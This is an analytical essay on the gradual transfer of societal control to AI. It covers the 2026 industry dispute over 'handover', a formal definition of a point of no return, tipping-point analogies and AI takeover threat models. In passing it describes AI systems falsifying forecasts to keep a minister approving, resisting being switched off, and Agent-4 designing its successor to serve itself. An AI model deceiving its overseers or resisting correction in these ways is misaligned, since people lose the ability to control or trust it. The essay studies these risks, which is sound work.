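# The Point of No Return in a Gradual Transfer of the Future to AI

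## How the future could pass to AI, and why the moment matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make many choices that people used to make, such as which bank payments look fraudulent or how to repair a faulty program. If this went on for long enough, AI systems rather than people might come to decide where civilisation is heading. Writers on AI disagree about whether that would be a disaster, a blessing or simply what happens next. They also disagree, though less openly, about whether it would happen through one identifiable decision or through thousands of small ones whose combined effect nobody tracked. The difference matters because the process may contain a point of no return, after which people have no realistic way to take the power back. A society can debate a single decision, attach conditions to it or vote it down, but it is much less clear how it could do any of that with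 a gradual change.

A transport ministry that chooses each year which roads and railways to build might hand that choice to an AI system in stages. At first, officials let the system draft assessments of the competing projects but still choose among them. After a few years of good drafts, they also ask it for a recommendation, which the minister signs unless something looks odd. Later, to clear a backlog, the ministry lets the system's choice take effect after ten days unless the minister overrules it. Each change is a delegation, which means letting an AI system make or effectively settle a decision that a person or institution used to make. The word "effectively" covers the second stage, where the minister still signs every recommendation but may no longer be making the decisions.

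A handover is the transfer to AI systems of the power to set the direction of human civilisation, by people who could have refused. Delegating one ministry's decisions about roads is far too small to count. In a takeover, AI systems seize that power against resistance or by deception. A ministry's system that falsified its traffic forecasts to keep the minister signing would be doing this on a tiny scale. Gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, requires neither a collective decision nor deception. The ministry, its suppliers, the banks that lend to them and the newspapers that report on them each delegate to AI for their own good reasons, until people have lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state. All three processes can end in succession, the state in which AI systems determine the long-term future, however that came about.

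These terms are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. A handover requires that people could have refused it, and the minister in the last stage has a chance to refuse every ten days.

### The dispute of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of some of the largest AI companies began to quarrel publicly about handover. By then, many insiders expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive soon.

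In an October lecture, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will surpass people and take increasing control of companies and governments, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said its adherents feel this is inevitable but don't necessarily think it is good. Ball despises the idea. He argued, in part, that an adherent five or ten years ago, told what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there has been. That is a fair point about the pace of change, but it doesn't settle whether AI will eventually take control, and Ball conceded that he might be wrong. If companies run by autonomous AI start to beat human competitors, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have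 to go.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, encountered the same mood soon after moving to San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule humanity permanently. He would prefer a different outcome but sees no other once superintelligence exists, and he prefers this one to his greatest fear, which is that everybody dies. Teslo's objection is mainly political. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent.

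Nobody has good figures for how common the view is. In *AI* (2026), the technology commentator Michael Parekh relays Teslo's guess that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community (the researchers and advocates who work on the dangers of AI) outside the labs hold some version of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the labs. This is one newcomer's estimate from conversations, and it combines people who welcome a handover with those who have merely given up on avoiding one.

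On 25 November, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She attributes to these employees the argument that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Similarly, in this argument, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control begins to look irrational, or even unethical.

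Mills connected this with remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that society would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also records Amodei saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

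Rivals had already opposed a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei replied to Axios within the day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the matter to the old argument about autocracy, in which a central authority might well decide more efficiently but people would still have no reason to give up governing themselves. He also accused unnamed competitors of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

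Opinions differ on whether the denial was credible. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The two judgements are closer than they look, because a person can sincerely oppose handing over society and still describe, one field at a time, a world in which it has happened.

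Mowshowitz thinks that intentions are irrelevant. He argues that most AI companies and their leaders know people do not want a handover but have nothing better to offer. Apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He tests the claim on a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, while well-behaved systems keep ahead of badly behaved ones and hold them below the level at which they could endanger the world. Barak grants that the current path will not achieve this. His proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and by Mowshowitz's account he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. That is a serious gap, but it does not show that every proposal must fail, and Mowshowitz says he would welcome a better plan. He also quotes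 an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, on why opposition in principle may not count for much. Roon says that whatever goal an organisation starts with, it ends up hastening the arrival of AI and handing more of itself over to it.

### What a handover might look like

Defenders of handover complain that critics conflate two ideas, which the essayist Scott Alexander separated in "Against Against Handover", published in October. In Parekh's summary, successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism puts human interests first and holds that they may be best served by giving control to aligned AIs, meaning AIs that reliably have the aims their makers or users want them to have. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

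He distinguishes five versions, which Parekh sets out along a scale that starts from human rule today: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Kemalism is the doctrine of Atatürk, founder of the Turkish republic, and the Turkish army long let elected governments rule while removing some that it thought had strayed from his principles. A night-watchman state, in political philosophy, protects people against force and fraud and leaves the rest to them. An AI modelled on either would presumably enforce certain limits and leave much of ordinary politics alone. The fifth version has no such restraint. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity, and he suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo reads him as favouring this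 version.

The argument depends mostly on the condition in that sentence, and defender and critic disagree about whether anyone could meet it. But some opponents would object even if someone did. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, lists Alexander's prompt alongside much smaller things, including a talk whose slides were full of words that Claude had obviously written, and a friend who broke a record in a video game he had never run by prompting Claude for a couple of days. Each gave Zhou the same feeling, so he evidently doesn't see the small surrenders as very different from the large one.

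*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a handover in more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published the scenario in July 2026 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its message is that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and to raise the permitted level of AI together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

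*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) gives the clearest account of what happens next. Alexander is sympathetic to the plan and wrote some of the scenario's text, but is not a co-author. Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". The American president and the Chinese leader still run things from day to day. If either attempts a coup or tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. The argument is that broken treaties, secret weapons projects and nuclear war are all cases of humans doing bad things, and that by 2040 it would be safer for the aligned AIs to hold those particular powers than for humans to.

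The authors attach conditions to the handover. Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, makes clear that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, notes that they seem careful not to call the handover wise. One of them was less guarded when discussing the scenario's far future under the announcement *AI 2040 Plan A*, and wrote that by that stage people should in practice mostly be handing off to the AIs. The same author admitted that it may be very difficult to make AIs philosophically competent enough.

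Reversibility is one of the plan's four principles, but Kokotajlo uses the term narrowly. Each of the two powers builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them, so that if the deal collapses, neither can race ahead with the computing power it gained while the deal held. This protects the years before 2040, but it gives nobody a way to take the missiles back from an AI that has them.

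### Completing a task and governing a society

In his defence, Amodei said the Axios report had conflated an AI that governs society with an AI that carries a single task through from start to finish. His examples of tasks, in Castro's account, include driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He is surely right about cases like these. The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination and can tell whether the car has got there. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, makes much the same reply to Axios, saying that of course some decision-making power goes to AIs, as it does whenever he has Claude write code.

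States have long delegated decisions without giving up control. A central bank sets interest rates, but few people conclude that it governs the country, because a parliament wrote its mandate and can rewrite it. One could see the transport ministry's AI the same way. Parliament sets the budget, the system picks the roads, the minister can overrule the system, and voters can dismiss the minister. On paper, the AI remains subject to democratic processes at every stage, as Amodei requires.

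The cases in between are harder. A system that picks the roads also influences which towns will grow. Together with other systems that allot research money, set energy prices and draft laws, it may decide most of what a government decides, although each system does only its own task. The choice of aims can also pass to AI. If the ministry asks its AI how much weight to give to short journeys versus quiet streets, and the minister signs the answer as routinely as the rest, the system is making policy as well as carrying it out. The AI systems Amodei describes, which distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding, seem to go well beyond carrying out policy, although he added that the distribution could derive from human values.

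His list of tasks includes writing software, but he makes an exception when AI helps to develop the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. He wants companies to be ready to slow down or stop in that case, because capabilities might advance faster than people can control them. Since the next generation of AI is itself largely software, it isn't enough to ask whether a piece of work has a beginning and an end. It also matters how the work affects people's ability to control what comes afterwards.

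In the *AI 2040* scenario, people make daily policy and AIs hold the veto, while in the ministry's last stage the AI makes daily policy and the minister holds the veto. Which of them hands government over to AI depends on whether governing means having the last word, as the AIs do in *AI 2040*, or making the decisions that shape people's lives, as the AI does in the ministry. A veto may also weaken over time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A minister in that position could still overrule the system, but would have no way of knowing when to do so.

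The dispute of 2026 left open whether, and when, enough delegated tasks amount to governing. The answer depends on whether there is a single moment after which people could not undo the transfer, or whether undoing it gradually becomes impossible over years. If there is no such moment, and nobody ever decided on the transfer as a whole, it may have been involuntary even though people chose every step. Teslo's worry about consent is hardest to answer here, because the ministry's ten-day rule, unlike the handover in *AI 2040*, provides no occasion to ask people. Whatever the answers to these questions, it also matters in practice whether anyone could detect that the transfer was becoming irreversible while there was still time to stop it.

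## What counts as a point of no return

Six years before he co-wrote *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters to anyone hoping to prevent a takeover is the day they lose the ability to change course. That day might come years before AI systems are visibly in political control, ordering people about and holding a monopoly on violence, which is what he thought people usually picture when they ask when AI will take over. He was thinking partly of careers. Someone who trains for six years to work on AI safety has trained for nothing if the last chance to influence the outcome disappears in year five, even if AI systems only take power in year fifteen.

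Kokotajlo gives three examples, and in all of them people still hold every public office. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon finish their own systems. There is too little time to persuade the rivals of the danger, and only another unaligned system could oppose theirs. An AI takeover may take years, but the outcome is settled. In the second, many weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve faster than the methods for aligning them, and they make so much money that proposals to slow down, or to keep AIs out of positions of power, are politically infeasible. In the third, which hardly requires capable AI, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

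Kokotajlo found the same idea in the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that with extinction and irrevocable collapse, people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" and not on the time of the event. Ord gave the example of climate change, whose effects arrive so late that the point of no return may have passed long before. At the end of the essay, Kokotajlo concedes that influence might decline over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the loss might already have begun. Readers noticed this concession, which is a large one for an essay with "the date" in its title.

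### Influence over what, and by what means

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post described a ball falling towards the ground and asked when it becomes too late to stop it. The answer depends on how somebody plans to stop it. A net that can stop a ball travelling at 20 metres per second will work for about the first two seconds of the fall, and one that can stop it at 30 metres per second will work for about three. So nobody can work out the point of no return first and then use it to choose a net. The commenter thought Kokotajlo had treated a fact about somebody's plans as a fact about the world.

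The same commenter doubted that the loss of something as complicated as influence could ever be traced to a single date. If prospects are as poor as Kokotajlo believes, the commenter argued, people lost some influence when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other research to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

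Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point to be relative to a particular "we" and the influence that group has now. The point comes when what little influence they have left "mostly dries up", however much they had five years ago. This deals with the case of the ancient Greeks, but not the case of the net. He doesn't specify which actions count or how little influence is too little, so two people could accept his definition and still give dates ten years apart.

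In *AI timelines and points of no return* (2025), Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the geopolitics of AI, distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn the systems off but no longer want to, perhaps because their economies, armies or love affairs depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point will quite likely come first, and that it is roughly as difficult to reverse as the hard one.

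Alfour's essay also describes the soft point as a lack of "geopolitical will" to switch the systems off, and a commenter objected that will comes and goes. Alfour thinks it is already inconceivable that a single G20 country would make a ban on superintelligence its own priority. The commenter disagreed, suggesting that China's leader might order a secret study of how to stop superintelligence, then demand negotiations and threaten nuclear war, or that a disastrous job market might lead voters to elect opponents of AI. Alfour answered that he meant something more lasting than a lack of interest, a situation so captive to AI that no independent will to govern remains. On that definition, saying the soft point has passed is a claim about every later year as well as the present one, and the unpopularity of a ban today is weak evidence for it.

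### A working definition

The definition used from here on borrows from all of these writers, though none of them offers it. It uses a distant horizon, say a hundred years from now, and a level *e* between 0 and 1. Let *p*(*t*) be the highest chance, over all the courses of action open to people at time *t*, that they regain the power to decide by that horizon (or keep it, if they still have it). The point of no return at level *e* is the earliest time from which *p* stays below *e*. Where no level is given, *e* is small, such as 0.05.

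A course of action is open if people could recognise it and carry it out with the knowledge, institutions and equipment they have at the time. Without this restriction, *p* would never fall, because, as another of Kokotajlo's commenters pointed out, people always "could" type in the code of a friendly superintelligence.

The horizon is a compromise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against inferring that a loss is permanent because people have not recovered by some arbitrary date. But with no horizon, a society that recovered after ten thousand years would count as never having lost much. The horizon also has to lie well beyond the period of interest, since *p* falls near the horizon simply because little time is left.

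Climate scientists already use a definition of this kind. *The point of no return for climate action*, a 2018 paper by Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, gives the latest year in which governments could start to act and still have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. That year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rose by 2 percent a year, and 2045 if it rose by 5 percent a year. For a 95 percent chance with the slower build-up, the deadline was 2022. Governments that missed the 2022 deadline could still have a 67 percent chance if they started by 2035.

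The transport ministry that hands its choice of roads and railways to an AI system is a small-scale example. Here *p* is the ministry's best chance of taking that choice back. The numbers are invented, and *p* falls steadily between the years shown.

| Year | *p* | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | The AI drafts assessments and officials choose |
| 2 | 0.85 | The ministry stops hiring planners |
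| 4 | 0.60 | Universities close their planning courses |
| 5 | 0.45 | The AI's choices take effect unless the minister objects |
| 7 | 0.20 | Most experienced planners have retired |
| 9 | 0.04 | Only AI systems can read the traffic records |
| 10 | 0.02 | Neighbouring countries have no planners to lend |

An official who checks once a year and wants to know when the odds turned against the ministry (*e* = 0.5) gets year 5. A colleague who wants to know when recovery became all but hopeless (*e* = 0.05) gets year 9. Their answers differ by four years even if they agree on every number in the table. If *p* had dropped from 0.95 to 0.02 within a single year, both would give the same date, and it would be natural to speak of a moment. Whether the word "point" still fits a slow decline is partly a question about vagueness.

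Suppose that in year 7 a neighbouring country offers to train new planners, which lifts *p* to 0.55 until the offer lapses a year later. Then year 5 was not the point of no return at level 0.5, because *p* did not stay below 0.5. Requiring *p* to stay below the level deals with the objection about fluctuating will, but it also makes the date depend on the future, and nobody in year 5 could have been sure that no such offer would come.

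This matters less when *p* is low. If the best available chance of recovery is 0.04, the chance that *p* will ever climb back to 0.5 is at most 0.08. A climb to 0.5 would bring an even chance of recovery, so if the chance of that climb were above 0.08, the overall chance of recovery would already have been above 0.04. People who estimate *p* correctly will therefore often see it return to 0.5 from just below, but rarely from near zero. But people may estimate *p* badly. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post noted that people also learn more about the task over the years, and an unexpected discovery could show that *p* had been higher than anyone thought.

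### Weak influence, high costs and late effects

People can have little influence now without having lost it for good. Kokotajlo confuses the two when he equates the date when it is too late to change direction with the date when people have "significantly less influence" than before. In Sienicki and Sienicki's stricter account, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't show permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more general point that societies often lose control of things and recover, provided that they have systems that can absorb the failure, reset and rebuild.

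So influence can be low while *p* is high, and the reverse can also happen. While the superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, people run everything, but by Kokotajlo's reckoning they have already lost. A formal right to appeal AI decisions can also add almost nothing to *p*. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that let people contest the decisions of AI systems but leave the auditing to other AI systems, so that challenges almost never succeed.

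People also confuse changes that are impossible to reverse with changes that are too expensive to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold". Past it, institutions could still rebuild human expertise, but only with investment so large and sustained that none could rationally make it while AI systems do the work better. Where the threshold lies depends on how quickly AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated, and which of their layers have lost capacity.

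The working definition can include cost. Let *p*(*t*, *c*) be the highest chance over the open actions that cost no more than *c*. Because these are only some of the open actions, *p*(*t*, *c*) can never be higher than *p*(*t*), and reversal can't become impossible before it becomes too costly. This supports Alfour's expectation that the soft point will come first, at least where people's reluctance is about cost. It doesn't support his view that the soft point is about as final as the hard one, because *c* can rise. For example, a country in which AI has just caused a disaster may well accept a cost that it refused the year before.

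A commitment can also take effect long after it is made. The climate scientist James Hansen and his co-authors estimated in *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) that about 2°C of further warming would occur even if nobody added to the pressure on the climate. They attributed 0.6°C of it to the slow warming of the oceans and 1.4°C to shrinking ice sheets and changing vegetation. In the ministry, the universities' decision to close their planning courses does no visible harm for years, because planners who trained earlier are still at work. When the shortage shows, a reopened course will need perhaps another decade to produce experienced planners.

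Finally, a point of no return is relative to a particular group. Kokotajlo's "we" meant people working to reduce risks from AI, who could lose their influence while governments kept theirs. A laboratory whose AI systems do most of its research may be unable to return to human researchers without falling hopelessly behind, while the state could still order that laboratory and its domestic rivals to stop. Every action open to one group is also open to humanity, so humanity's chance of recovery is at least as high as the best chance any single group could give it. Humanity's point of no return therefore can't come before that of any group trying to restore human power. It may come later, because groups can succeed together where each would fail alone. But a plan that requires the US and Chinese governments to agree is no more likely to succeed than they are to agree.

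### Hysteresis and overshoot

Reversing a switch often takes a larger change in conditions than causing it did, a property that physicists call hysteresis. Suppose the ministry switches to its AI system when the system becomes 20 percent cheaper than human planners. Ten years later, the system's price rises to match the cost of human planners, but the ministry doesn't switch back because it would first have to find and train new staff. It might do so only if the AI became 50 percent more expensive than human planners. Between those two prices, the ministry would keep whichever arrangement it already had.

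*The enrichment paradox* (2026) finds a severe form of this in a mathematical model of skill. In the model, people build new skill from the skill they already have, so those with almost none learn almost nothing. If a society fully delegates a capability and then loses the AI, recovery depends on a small amount of outside education and is orders of magnitude slower than the original loss. The paper presents this irreversibility as a result rather than an assumption, but it follows almost directly from the choice to multiply learning by existing skill. Real beginners also have books, recordings and foreign teachers. Because the model allows recovery, however slow, whether the loss counts as a point of no return depends on the time horizon.

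*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that one generic definition of a tipping point is a state in which a small change in conditions can change the system greatly, and that scientists often add abruptness and irreversibility to the definition. In this report, a tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a system moves to a different stable state by its own dynamics. Whether anyone can still bring the system back is a separate question. Systems with tipping points commonly show hysteresis, which means that returning the pressure to its level just before the tipping point does not restore the earlier state.

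*Target atmospheric CO2* similarly distinguishes a tipping level from a point of no return. A tipping level is the amount of pressure on the climate that, if it lasts long enough, produces a particular consequence, such as the loss of an ice sheet. A point of no return is a state of the climate beyond which the consequence is inevitable even if the pressure falls. Hansen and his co-authors found tipping levels easier to estimate, because the Earth's distant past shows what sustained levels of pressure led to. We have no comparable record of societies delegating their decisions to AI.

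In *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) used a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, to show that a system can cross a threshold without passing the point of no return. They assumed that the circulation would eventually collapse if warming stayed above 4°C. In one run, warming peaked one degree above this threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The flow fell from 9 to 2 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second) and did not recover. In another run, warming peaked two degrees above the threshold, and the flow weakened sharply but recovered because the overshoot was shorter, with warming settling within 1,150 years.

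For a simple rise and fall, the overshoot is safe if *x* < 16(*τ*/*d*)². Here *x* is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance from the threshold down to the final level, *d* is the time spent above the threshold, and *τ* is the time the system needs to recover from a disturbance. An overshoot equal to that distance is safe for up to four recovery times, and one a quarter as large is safe for up to eight. In Ritchie and colleagues' models, this means the ice cap and the Atlantic circulation can withstand an overshoot for centuries, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon can withstand one for only decades or even years.

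*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the safe limit for short overshoots is substantially smaller than the earlier theory suggested. Ritchie and colleagues treated each system on its own, whereas *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) considers cases in which one system pushes another over its threshold. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Lade, a scientist not involved in the research, worried that people would misread Ritchie and colleagues' result as permission to do nothing for a century.

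Nobody has measured a recovery time for a civil service or a legal system, so none of these figures carry over to AI, but the reasoning about dates does. Suppose a society passes a tipping point in year 20, the change becomes lasting if the society stays past that point for *k* years, and any remedy takes *L* years to work. The remedy must then start by year 20 + *k* − *L*. If retired experts remain available for eight years and rebuilding their institutions takes five, people have until year 23, three years after the tipping point. If rebuilding takes eighteen years, they have to start by year 10, a decade before the tipping point, when any statistical warning signals might still be faint.

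Some systems can pass a point of no return because conditions change too fast, even if there is no critical level to cross. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) models plants and the animals that graze on them. The animals thrive when the plants' growth rate rises slowly, but die out when it rises too fast, because the plants become too tall or too dense to graze. This happens even though a healthy balance was possible at every stage. Human institutions may similarly be able to adapt to a certain amount of delegation over forty years but not over four, in which case limiting only the amount would not protect them.

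O'Keeffe and Wieczorek also found "points of return tipping", where the system would have been fine had the trend continued, but the attempt to reverse it causes a collapse. A slower reversal is sometimes more likely to succeed. For example, if AI systems ran the electricity grid and few human operators remained, switching those systems off overnight could do more lasting damage than leaving them on for another ten years while new operators trained.

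## The case that there would be one decisive moment

In the transport ministry, the chance of taking decisions back fell over nine years, and no single year did most of the damage. The transfer that matters most might go differently, with nearly all of the loss falling within a few months and depending on one choice. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People can take power back from AI systems only while those systems cannot resist or outplay them.
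2. Once AI systems do AI research, people could lose that advantage within months.
3. A few identifiable companies and governments control whether AI systems do that research.
4. So some decision of theirs would be the decisive one.

The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the other three, because a company can control whether something happens without ever deciding on it. A landlord, for example, controls whether a roof leaks but may never decide to let it leak.

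The first premise is most plausible if AI systems act as a single opponent. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes a "trust-handoff", in which people let AI systems reach a position from which they could take over if they tried, from a "decision-handoff", in which AI systems in practice make the important decisions, even if a human still signs them. A commenter objected that the employees of the world's companies and governments could also expropriate every shareholder if they all acted together. Nobody describes shareholders as having handed power to their employees. If rival AI systems checked one another in a similar way, people might recover power from systems that were each far more capable than any person.

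### How quickly people could lose the advantage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines how fast the change could be. In its scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and together they make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. At that rate, if a legislature took six months to pass a law, algorithms would advance in that time by as much as they once would have in 26 years.

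The main evidence that something like this could happen soon is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast that the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026. It estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All its authors now think this will likely happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

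Lifland and colleagues had changed their minds quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines hadn't changed much. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

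The estimate behind this change is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. The group's simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, with the latest based on AI workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. An adjusted version of its main model gives February 2027, but that model had just failed to predict the speed-up, and METR reached no strong conclusion about why. The group warns that the modelling may contain errors, but thinks it very unlikely that any would undermine the high-level conclusions.

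The same people also give some of the strongest reasons to expect a slower course. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. They also expected growth in training compute (the computing power used to build models) and in the human workforce to slow. Automated researchers need compute too, to run experiments. In the scenario, Agent-4's copies do the work of roughly 15 million people but speed up progress on algorithms only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough compute. If compute limits research more than the scenario assumes, the gain from automation could be much smaller.

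The February comparison is partly out of date, because Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. The argument about compute is harder to dismiss, since nobody has yet seen what millions of automated researchers could do with limited compute.

For the second premise, though, how long the change lasts matters more than when it begins. *AI 2027* depicts about a year between fully automated coding and superintelligence. At 65 percent of that pace, the change would take about eighteen months, which is still quick for a parliament but long enough for a company's board to reconsider more than once. The speed is also partly a choice. Axios reports that the slowdown in *AI 2040* is meant to stretch one year of development to about a decade.

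The third premise depends on how many developers are near the front. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind when the story begins. A later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, which it describes as closer to the situation at the start of 2026. If one of these three companies stopped short of a step, the others could take it within weeks. The decisive choice would then belong to whoever could bind all three, most likely a government. Many people inside the companies seem to agree. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank that assessed their argument.

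### Research, instructions and law

Letting AI systems direct the research that builds their successors is the most natural candidate for the decisive step. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, described "AI handoff" broadly in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) as the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems. Its researchers later narrowed the term in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), applying it to the leading companies' continuing delegation of all AI research and development to internal AI agents, including high-level decisions such as whether a model is safe and whether to deploy it. Handoff is complete once no human remains in the loop.

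In Pistillo and colleagues' account, a company delegates in stages, as the transport ministry did. Competition adds to the pressure to delegate, because any work that people still do begins to slow the agents down. The process is already some way along. Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. Apollo wants governments to have much more information about this automation, and Mowshowitz notes that Apollo is asking for reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated.

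Apollo's account supports the idea that a handful of companies control the step, but it also suggests that any one of them is less likely to take it all at once. The day the last human stops reviewing the AI's work would be easy to date, but it may not matter much if that person had been approving everything for a year. A better candidate for the decisive moment would be the day a company lets AI systems both design the next model and judge whether it is safe. Until then, people have some independent way to discover that an earlier delegation went wrong.

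Someone else might choose as the decisive moment the point when people instruct a system they trust with humanity's direction. Alexander's open-ended prompt for a godlike AI would be an extreme case. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing off to philosophically reflective AIs, partly because they are more likely to answer important moral questions correctly. On that view, the choice of system and its instructions could matter enormously. The people giving the instructions would also know that they were making a choice.

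But an instruction is final only if the system will not accept a correction. If people can put it in charge on Monday and stop it on Tuesday, they haven't lost anything for good. The more important decisions come earlier, when developers settle whose corrections the system will accept. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a whole committee of executives and officials must approve any change to the Spec, a document containing the goals and rules that OpenBrain's models should follow. The Spec also emphasises that AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. This makes it harder for one ambitious member to seize control, but it also prevents people outside the committee from correcting the systems without its consent. In the other ending, the Spec hardly matters, because Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4 instead.

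The AI systems might also give power back voluntarily. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests they might decide the handoff was a mistake because it lacked broader consensus, or might finish a limited task and return control before the next phase. The first premise is about people *taking* power back, but the working definition of a point of no return counts any way of regaining it. If such a return were likely enough, people could lose every means of compelling the AI systems without passing the point of no return.

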